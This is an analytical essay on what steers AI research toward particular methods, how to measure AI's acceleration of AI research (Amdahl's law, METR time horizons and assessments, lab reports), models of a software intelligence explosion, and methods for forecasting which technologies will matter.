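Several rivals to deep learning lost ground quickly after about 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), which summarises Koch and Peterson's results, lists boosting (combining many weak predictors into a strong one), Bayesian networks (which represent probable causes and effects) and support vector machines (which separate examples into classes). Koch and Peterson are right to blame benchmarks only in part. Scoring by accuracy favours whatever method predicts best with the data and chips of the time, which isn't always deep learning. Support vector machines did well on benchmarks when neural networks were unfashionable. Boosting remains popular for data in tables, so a method can fade from research papers while people continue to use it.

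Benchmarks can even break lock-in. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning before its results on ImageNet. He thinks the field might otherwise have taken many more years to accept it. Anyone could check the scores, so researchers could judge an unpopular method by its results. But judging methods by their current scores puts those that would need five years of work to catch up at a disadvantage.

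Chance matters more when scores are close. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas over small gains on leaderboards, cites evidence that rankings often depend on the choice of test set and that random variation between training runs can be larger than reported improvements. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* defends benchmarks on their record. AI researchers put test data online and competed on it for years, where statisticians would have kept it secret, yet benchmarks still guided the field to deep learning. Both can be right, because gaps between scores vary in size. In 2012 the winning network on ImageNet had an error rate of about 15 per cent and the runner-up 26 per cent, a gap far too large to be luck, whereas a lead of half a point is much weaker evidence.

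### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. They studied 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task:

$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here *n* is the number of datasets, *x*_i is how often papers use dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average use. The score is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. If papers use four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, the score is 0.60. The median score across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60.

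After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the score rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The estimated rise was smaller in language research, where whether the score rose or fell depended on the statistical model. A few elite institutions produced most of the dominant datasets, and in most tasks the majority of papers used datasets created for a different task.

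However, the Gini coefficient can rise without any loss of choice. If papers use four datasets 25 times each, the coefficient is 0. If researchers then add four new datasets and use each once, it rises to 0.53, although nobody has abandoned the old ones. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a growing number of little-used datasets. The finding that a few institutions supply the main datasets doesn't have this problem, and it is better evidence of who sets the direction of research.

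### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at the whole field. They used a program to sort the abstracts of AI preprints into topics and tracked three kinds of diversity. Balance measures how evenly papers are spread over topics, much like the generality index. Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each has. Rao–Stirling diversity combines the two:

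$$D=\sum_{i\neq j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

where *p*_i is the share of topic *i* and *d*_ij is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, based on how rarely they occur in the same papers. A field split evenly between two very similar topics, with a distance of 0.1, scores 0.05. With a distance of 0.9 it scores 0.45.

Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, then levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another sorting program and equal numbers of papers from each year. They mostly found the same pattern, though some versions showed a decline at the end. AI research had therefore stopped getting broader by 2020, but had not clearly become narrower.

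That result may hide a narrowing of methods, because the topics include applications as well as techniques. If everyone used deep learning but applied it to more and more subjects, measured diversity would rise. The shares of topics associated with symbolic methods and with statistical methods other than deep learning did fall.

Papers involving companies were less diverse than others in random samples of 1,000. A regression on 188 organisations gives only weak evidence of the same pattern, because the gap between companies and other organisations is large enough to be unlikely by chance in only 5 of its 18 versions. Some of the organisations with the least diverse research were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, so company money explains at most part of the lack of diversity.

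Scientific fields more widely may also be settling on a stable set of tools. Wu and Murray (2026), in *The software space of science*, tracked mentions of 520 programs in 1.3 million papers from 2004 to 2021. They listed the programs each discipline used unusually often in each five-year period, then measured the overlap between consecutive lists as the number of programs on both divided by the number on either. This overlap rose steadily in the natural, technical and social sciences. Most disciplines also came to draw their specialised software from fewer groups of related programs.

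Part of the increase may be statistical, because fewer programs will move on and off a discipline's list by chance as the number of papers grows. Wu and Murray also say that their data can't distinguish lock-in from maturity, in which scientists have found good tools. They do give one clear case of a bad tool surviving. Geneticists still use Excel years after learning that it turns gene names such as SEPT2 into dates. Most of the papers are biomedical and all predate AI coding assistants, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI research today.

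### The case that better approaches win

The best-known argument that methods win on merit is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then stalls. In chess, many researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by massive search. Go followed the same pattern two decades later. Speech recognition moved from rules about words and sounds to statistics, and computer vision from hand-designed features to learned ones.

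The speech example counts most against the hardware lottery, because statistical methods won there on ordinary processors, decades before anyone trained networks on graphics chips. The same result in several fields, on different machines, is hard to explain as luck. But the essay helps much less in choosing between two methods that can both use a lot of computation, such as attention and convolution. That choice depends on which kind of computation the available chips do efficiently, and hardware mattered in this way even for Deep Blue, which ran on chips that IBM had designed for chess.

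Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued more broadly in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a new technology only creates an option, and that military and economic competition forces people to take it. People can keep an uncompetitive technology for a while. By his account, Japan's rulers suppressed firearms for about two centuries, but the country had to modernise after American steamships arrived in 1853. Britain kept small local power stations until they became too expensive compared with a national grid.

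Dafoe thinks that many claims of path dependence are overstated. He argues that the key ideas in neural networks had to wait for cheap computing, and that once it was cheap, some PhD student would soon have found them anyway. Hooker looks at much the same facts and sees decades of delay that better hardware could have shortened. They disagree mainly about whether anyone could have paid for that hardware. The attempts to build it that Hooker describes failed because they had too few customers, which supports Dafoe. But demand for video games then happened to fund suitable chips, so when neural networks succeeded still depended on something unrelated to their merits.

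Competition can also narrow a field. Klinger and colleagues review economic models in which researchers crowd into the dominant technology, or companies race for the quickest gains, even though society would do better if some of them kept working on alternatives. Competition can select the best approach only from those that someone has paid to develop, with the tools available.

### Telling steering from merit

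One way to test whether a method won on merit is to give its rivals the same tuning effort or computing power. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned several language-model designs automatically, and the standard LSTM beat newer designs that had better published scores. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team trained a convolutional network with about as much computing power as the Transformers that had overtaken such networks in image recognition, and it did about equally well. Merit alone therefore doesn't explain the switch to Transformers for images. It is a better explanation for language, where the Transformer's measured lead over the LSTM grows with compute.

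Comparing methods by both operation count and training time can help show whether a chip favours one of them. Suppose method A needs 10²¹ operations and keeps a chip working at half its maximum speed, while method B needs half as many operations but runs at only 5 per cent of maximum speed. B takes five times as long, so a laboratory that compares only training times will reject it. On a chip with the same maximum speed that could run B at half that speed, B would take half as long as A. If a method needs fewer operations but takes longer, the chip may be the problem. But there may be no affordable chip that could run the method well, so assessors also need to estimate what a suitable one would cost.

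The most convincing evidence comes from how researchers respond when costs change. If an approach leads on merit at current costs, they should leave it once a rival becomes cheaper, but if they are locked in, they will stay. After 2012, most of computer vision moved to neural networks within a few years, so researchers were not strongly attached to the older methods.

### Non-Transformer models, other chips and training environments

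Recent hybrid models are a fairly good test of the Transformer's position, because its demands on hardware have grown. A standard Transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so generation slows and uses more memory as a text grows. This became a bigger problem when reasoning models began to write very long answers, and laboratories responded by replacing some of the attention. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi Linear, in which three quarters of the attention layers use a fixed-size memory instead. Moonshot trained it and a full-attention model with the same recipe, and reported that the hybrid scored better and generated text up to six times faster when the input was a million tokens long.

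In the same month another Chinese company, MiniMax, made the opposite choice. Its earlier models were hybrids, but it built M2 with full attention. MiniMax said that its hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time but were worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. It also said that the software for running hybrids efficiently was immature. M2 is therefore evidence that both a design's merits and the available tools influence which design a company chooses.

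Together, these cases suggest that laboratories can move away from the pure Transformer when they benefit from doing so. But chips have also shaped the alternatives. In 2024, Mamba's designers simplified it so that graphics chips could do most of its computation as matrix multiplication. This made its core operation two to eight times faster but the design less flexible.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers might cause researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. This is a weak example, because prominent text diffusion models, such as LLaDA (2025), are Transformers trained with a different method and need much the same hardware.

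Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and in 2025 Huawei trained large models on its own Ascend chips. Both companies describe these models as Transformers, so Nvidia's chips alone don't explain why the design is so widely used. However, TPUs and Ascend chips are also built around matrix multiplication, so these examples don't show which methods would do well on a very different machine.

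Software still seems to be a barrier to switching chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs. Google would have little reason to do this if customers could already move their code to TPUs easily.

Reinforcement-learning environments now serve some of the purposes that benchmarks used to serve. An environment gives a model a task, tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and an automatic check of whether the model succeeded. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it is also used to train the model, so it should influence the direction of research more strongly. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

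Research may favour tasks that a computer can check. Faster progress in programming and mathematics fits this, but many customers pay for AI to write code, so demand could explain part of it. A better test is whether a subject attracts more research once it becomes easier to check. In 2025, researchers at Scale AI trained models on medical questions using rubrics, lists of criteria that another model applies to each answer, and the answers improved. If laboratories now put more work into such subjects, that would be evidence that the lack of a checker had held them back.

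Many of these environments are private, so small outside teams can't use them to show that a method works, as they could with ImageNet. In 2012, three researchers with two gaming graphics cards used ImageNet to show that an unpopular method worked.

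## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Laboratories use reinforcement-learning environments to train AI systems to write code, and then use those systems to build the next ones. AI systems therefore pass the first check for compounding, as accurate lathes did when people used them to make better lathes. Measuring how much the systems help is harder. A system may do one task in a tenth of the time but barely speed up the project, because that task is only a small part of the work.

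### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work go *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If 60 per cent of the work goes ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time, so it goes 2.2 times faster. Other values give:

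| Share of the work AI speeds up | That work goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 60% | 1.4× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 10× |

If AI already does 60 per cent of the work ten times faster, the total speedup is 2.2 times. Speeding up that same work further adds little, because the total can never exceed 2.5 times. If AI did 90 per cent of the work at that speed, the total speedup would rise to 5.3 times.

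A common mistake is to measure *p* after the change. In the 60 per cent example, the researcher now spends only 13 per cent of her time on the work that AI speeds up (0.06 divided by 0.46). Putting 13 per cent into the formula would give a speedup of 1.13 instead of 2.2.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same project with the same mix of tasks. But a researcher who can get charts with almost no effort will ask for twenty instead of two. The formula leaves out the value of the other eighteen, though they are less useful than the two she would have drawn anyway.

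### What AI systems can do on their own

To estimate *p*, we need to know which tasks AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes skilled people, mostly by timing them, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

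$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

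A system that fails half the time still needs somebody to check its work. If *k* is 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 4.8 hours. Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and had often guessed how long people would take on them.

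Small failure rates add up when a project has many steps. Ai2 (2026), a research institute, asked agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to start from a research idea, write working code and report the results. Its best agent often completed 60 to 70 per cent of the steps but did only 3 per cent of the tasks perfectly. If a task had eight independent steps and an agent got each one right 65 per cent of the time, it would complete about 3 per cent of tasks perfectly, since 0.65⁸ is about 0.03. Raising the success rate per step to 95 per cent would raise perfect completions to 66 per cent, so moderate gains in reliability can produce sudden gains in usefulness.

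Research also involves choosing experiments and inventing methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested both by having agents improve a measurable score without internet access. The models differed a lot in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on whole research projects. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, was given the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for graphics chips for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

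The logs help explain the low scores. The agent proposed ideas similar to the human authors' ideas, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterward. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with over half of the model budget unspent.

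Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of software probably didn't cause them. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some on a larger set of papers.

Agents do much better when people have already defined a score for the problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents beat human experts at improving language models of about GPT-2's level and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. But people first had to set these goals and decide how to measure success.

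### How much faster laboratories are working

The best way to measure the effect on researchers would be a randomised trial. METR ran one with open-source programmers in early 2025, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. That result is out of date for current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

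METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 but could no longer get a reliable answer, because a growing number of developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would understate the speedup. AlphaFold was also hard to study because almost everyone wanted to use it.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers' median estimate was that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of 3. Speed rises more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold increase in their output. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey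 in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out the effect from something countable. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and code output rises by a factor *M* while everything else stays the same, a standard production function gives the researcher's total gain as

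$$U=M^{\beta}$$

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is 2.8. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 with the same numbers because it assumes that extra code is useless without more of everything else. Kwa argues that the figure of 8 is evidence against that assumption. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would have put the time they saved into the other work, and code output could at most have doubled.

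This argument fails if much of the extra code is worthless. AI-written code also tends to be longer, and Kwa estimates that correcting for length could reduce the gain to about 2 times. His central estimate is 2.5 times. He also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. By this rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up research by 1.8 times if the amount of compute stayed the same.

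OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured activity in more detail. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human working day. That second figure measures running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, so it includes time agents spend on dead ends. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired many more chips.

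OpenAI's figures on success and supervision are more useful. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

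These results are poor compared with METR's time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent success, the horizon implied by a model's benchmark scores is 33 times the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times the one Google measured. Part of the gap may come from researchers handing over vague or impossible tasks, which benchmarks leave out. Naam also inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. But someone estimating *p* for a real laboratory should use success rates on the laboratory's own tasks, including the vague ones, because AI has to take over those tasks.

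### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct estimate of the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied private data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

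METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists results from other versions of the analysis, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in Anthropic's public models alone.

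METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.8 that Kwa calculated from different data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

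Still, METR compared one company before and after, with no control group. Other developers would be the natural controls, but they were using AI too. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure.

A claim about pace also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Suppose an index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. If each point in the higher range represents half as much improvement, progress did not accelerate. Comparing how much researcher time and compute it takes to reach a fixed result would avoid this problem, though laboratories would still have to find that result hard.

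### When software progress could feed itself

A laboratory can work twice as fast without its progress continuing to accelerate. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research. In their model, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of doublings in software efficiency that follow from one doubling of cumulative research input.

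If *S* is software efficiency, *R* is all the research done so far, and the number of chips is fixed, then

$$S=R^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=c\,S$$

The second equation holds because the size of the AI workforce is proportional to *S*. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of cumulative research makes software 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient, and the workforce grows by the same factor. The next doubling needs twice as much work but takes less time, because the workforce has more than doubled. If *r* is 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.7-fold and the next doubling takes longer. Progress therefore accelerates without more chips if *r* is above 1, which corresponds to φ above 1 in the general growth equation.

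Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the model gives:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 49 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 44 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 14 months |

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past gains in software with the research effort behind them. Epoch AI's estimates include about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* could well be above 1. In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They spread probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, which implies a 58 per cent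 chance that *r* starts above 1. After allowing for *r* to fall as software nears its limits, they put the chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent.

These probabilities are careful guesses based on a few historical series. The range for *r* extends from a rapid slowdown to explosive growth, so the model is more useful for showing what the outcome depends on than for predicting it.

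### Compute, scale and parallel work

The most common objection is that AI systems doing research need chips for their experiments as well as to run themselves. If the speed of research is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45 and compute is fixed, doubling the workforce speeds up research by only 46 per cent. Progress then accelerates only if 0.55 × *r* is above 1, so *r* must be more than 1.8. Within Davidson and Houlden's range, the chance of that is 31 per cent, compared with 58 per cent without this adjustment for compute. If an estimate of *r* already allows for limited compute, applying the adjustment would count compute twice, so anyone using an estimate should check what was counted as research input.

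Labour and compute may also be harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. If they combine as in Amdahl's law, with half of the work depending on each, even unlimited labour could at most double the speed of research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that Anthropic has already achieved roughly that doubling without running into the limit, and that this rules out the strongest versions of the objection. This claim is a little too strong, because AI's share of the acceleration is closer to 1.7 times and METR would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and made only a minor update on this point.

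A better reply is that AI systems might learn to choose experiments well enough to get the same knowledge from fewer chips. If they needed half as many, that alone would make research 1.37 times as fast, assuming an exponent of 0.45 on compute. Better software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. But this helps less if the important experiments are the largest ones, which need more compute as models grow.

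The largest past gains came from techniques that depend on scale, above all the Transformer, which would have been worth much less if training compute had not grown. The objection about scale is that there might be fewer such gains to find if the number of chips were fixed. Davidson treats METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic's computing power was growing quickly while METR measured its progress. Kwa puts the growth of compute at threefold a year. Nobody has observed a leading laboratory improve its algorithms for several years without more chips.

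A third problem, which Epoch AI raised in July 2026, is that research parallelises imperfectly. A thousand researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If effective effort grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a thousand times as many would do only 32 times as much. Estimates of *r* already include some of this loss, because past research effort grew mainly through hiring. The loss could be larger for AI researchers, because their numbers might grow far faster than any human team's. But AI researchers can think faster than people, and making a single researcher ten times as fast adds no duplicated work.

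Eth and Davidson also concluded that the time needed to train each new model would slow the acceleration but probably not prevent it, since some software improvements don't require training a model from scratch.

### Does AI help favour checkable problems?

AI assistance changes the direction of research if it speeds up some kinds of project more than others. Suppose a laboratory divides its time equally between checkable projects, whose results a computer can score, and open-ended projects, and finishes equal numbers of each. AI makes 80 per cent of the work on checkable projects ten times faster, but only 40 per cent of the work on open-ended ones. By Amdahl's law, checkable projects become 3.6 times faster overall and open-ended projects 1.6 times faster. Checkable projects therefore rise from 50 to 70 per cent of finished work, even if the laboratory still divides its time equally.

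There is good evidence that AI systems are better at work that can be checked. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are still poor judges of research proposals too, at least on a test Anthropic built from researchers' preferences. Epoch AI found a speedup in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

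The training method is a likely reason. Newsroom America notes that developers find reinforcement learning harder to use when nobody can define success clearly, or when it takes a long time to find out whether an idea worked. Both problems are common when researchers pick a new direction.

OpenAI's records show that in January 2026, researchers mostly used agents to write code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind of use had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. People still chose the direction of research, though AI had changed how much effort each option took.

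An AI laboratory can redirect computing power within days when conditions change. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to that class of model for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. This shift was a response to the restriction rather than to AI assistance.

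None of this proves that AI has drawn researchers away from open-ended problems. It could have the opposite effect if agents take over the checkable work and people spend the time saved on open-ended problems. Researchers may also make more problems checkable by finding ways to score them. They could test for a shift directly by sorting projects by how checkable their results were before AI tools spread, then comparing how much time and compute each group received afterwards.

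### Metrics for tracking automation

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Together with the other studies, it suggests a fairly short list:

| Metric | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time or cost, compared with human labour | How much AI work a laboratory uses | Counts failed and unnecessary work |
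| Lines of code and experiments per researcher | Research activity | AI writes longer code, and more chips allow more experiments |
| Success and intervention rates on delegated tasks, by length | Which work AI can take over | Researchers may delegate only tasks they expect to succeed |
| Researchers' time by activity | Which work still holds projects up | Needs records from before AI tools spread |
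| Share of decisions about what to study that AI makes | Control over direction | People may approve suggestions without much thought |
| Growth of a capability index | Overall pace | Depends on the scale, and on growth in compute |

To measure pace, the most useful data are the time researchers spend on each activity and its success rate, because together these give *p* and help to estimate *s*. Running time and lines of code are easier to collect but can grow tenfold without much effect on research. To measure direction, laboratories would also need to break the figures down by type of project, including how much compute each type receives.

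Single thresholds work badly when measurements are very uncertain. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The confidence interval for the 1.97 estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, so the true speedup could have been below or above 2. Readers would have learned more from the estimate and its interval than from the comparison with 2.

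A laboratory could get better evidence by giving each new internal model to a random half of its teams a few weeks early and comparing how much time and compute each half needed to reach the same results. Developers who refuse to work without AI would probably accept the previous model for a few weeks. The two halves would have to avoid sharing code that the new model wrote, and the trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next. But it would have a control group, which METR's assessment of Anthropic lacked.

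## Judging which new technologies will matter most

A laboratory deciding what to build next has no before-and-after data, but it can still use the methods for measuring past technologies, with forecasts in place of measurements. It can list the candidates, map what depends on what, estimate each candidate's gain and next-best alternative, and ask experts about whatever is still uncertain. It's then worth testing the method on a past year, because a ranking of future technologies can't be checked until it is too late to use.

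### Listing the candidates

People tend to list technologies that are already famous, so it helps to have a source of candidates that doesn't rely on memory. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) tested whether programs could predict which AI topics researchers would combine next in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*. They extracted 64,719 concepts, such as "decision tree", from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 preprints, and linked two concepts whenever they appeared together. Ten methods then took the pairs that no paper had yet combined and ranked them by how likely researchers were to combine them within one, three or five years.

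The measure of accuracy was the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random pair that researchers later combined above a random pair that they didn't. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The best methods reached 93 per cent, and over 99.5 per cent for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

A list of predictions would be less accurate than an AUC of 93 per cent suggests, because researchers combined only 1 to 3 per cent of the pairs. Suppose they combine 200 pairs out of 10,000. A method with that AUC might identify 80 per cent of those and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. Its list would have 160 correct pairs and 980 wrong ones, so only 14 per cent would be right. That is seven times better than picking pairs at random, and good enough for a first list of candidates.

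Much of the accuracy in predicting links between concepts comes from the concepts' popularity. One method just added up how many links each concept already had, and it beat some of the machine-learning methods. A laboratory that followed this rule would mostly join crowded areas. Krenn and colleagues also point out that predicting a link does not show how important it is.

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, used citations to measure importance in optics and quantum physics. Their program predicted which untried pairs of concepts would be highly cited three years later. Its top suggestion, out of about 694 million untried pairs, was to combine renewable energy with cancer cells. The AUC was above 90 per cent in most tests, but most untried pairs stay untried and get no citations, so this was largely a test of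 predicting which pairs researchers would combine. When the test covered only pairs that researchers did combine, and the program had to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, the AUC fell to about 67 per cent. This lower figure is the better guide to how well the method predicts importance.

Patents can also supply candidates. In *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018) compared each patent's network centrality with that of patents of a similar age. This identified significant patents earlier than counting citations did. They found early identification harder for patents than for scientific papers, which collect citations faster.

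### Drawing what depends on what

A technology tree is a diagram with arrows from each technology to the ones that require it. A bottleneck map also marks the requirements that nobody yet knows how to meet.

The chip industry's trade associations published a well-known roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, until 2016. Its tables listed what manufacturers would need for each future generation of chips, such as finer lines and thinner insulating layers. The colour of each entry showed whether manufacturers had a solution, knew of one they could develop, or knew of none. Entries with no known solution were red, and engineers called the point where a table filled with red the "red brick wall". Researchers could use the red entries to find useful problems to work on.

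The roadmap probably affected the direction of research as well. Suppliers planned their investments around its dates, which helped make the forecasts come true. The roadmap also rested on the assumption that the goal was to keep shrinking much the same kind of chip, so an idea for a very different machine wouldn't have filled any gap in its tables.

A tree can also give dates. A technology that needs several things has to wait for the last of them, and if there are several routes to it, the quickest one decides when it arrives:

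$$T=\min_{\text{routes}}\;\max_{\text{requirements}}\;t$$

Suppose one route to a capability needs a chip that will be ready in 2028 and a dataset that will be ready in 2031. Another route needs a training method that will be ready in 2030 and a simulator that will be ready in 2033. The capability will then arrive in 2031, by the first route. Finishing the chip sooner would not change that date. Finishing the dataset three years sooner would bring the capability forward to 2028, but finishing it even earlier would not help, because the chip would not be ready. If nobody ever made the dataset, the capability would arrive by the second route in 2033, two years later. The dataset is therefore the bottleneck, even though the capability could be reached without it.

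Dependency trees that give each requirement a single date tend to be too optimistic. If a technology needs five things, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all five will be ready by then is only 3 per cent (0.5⁵). The true chance is usually higher, because the same advance often helps with several requirements, but it is still well below 50 per cent.

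### Estimating gains that haven't arrived

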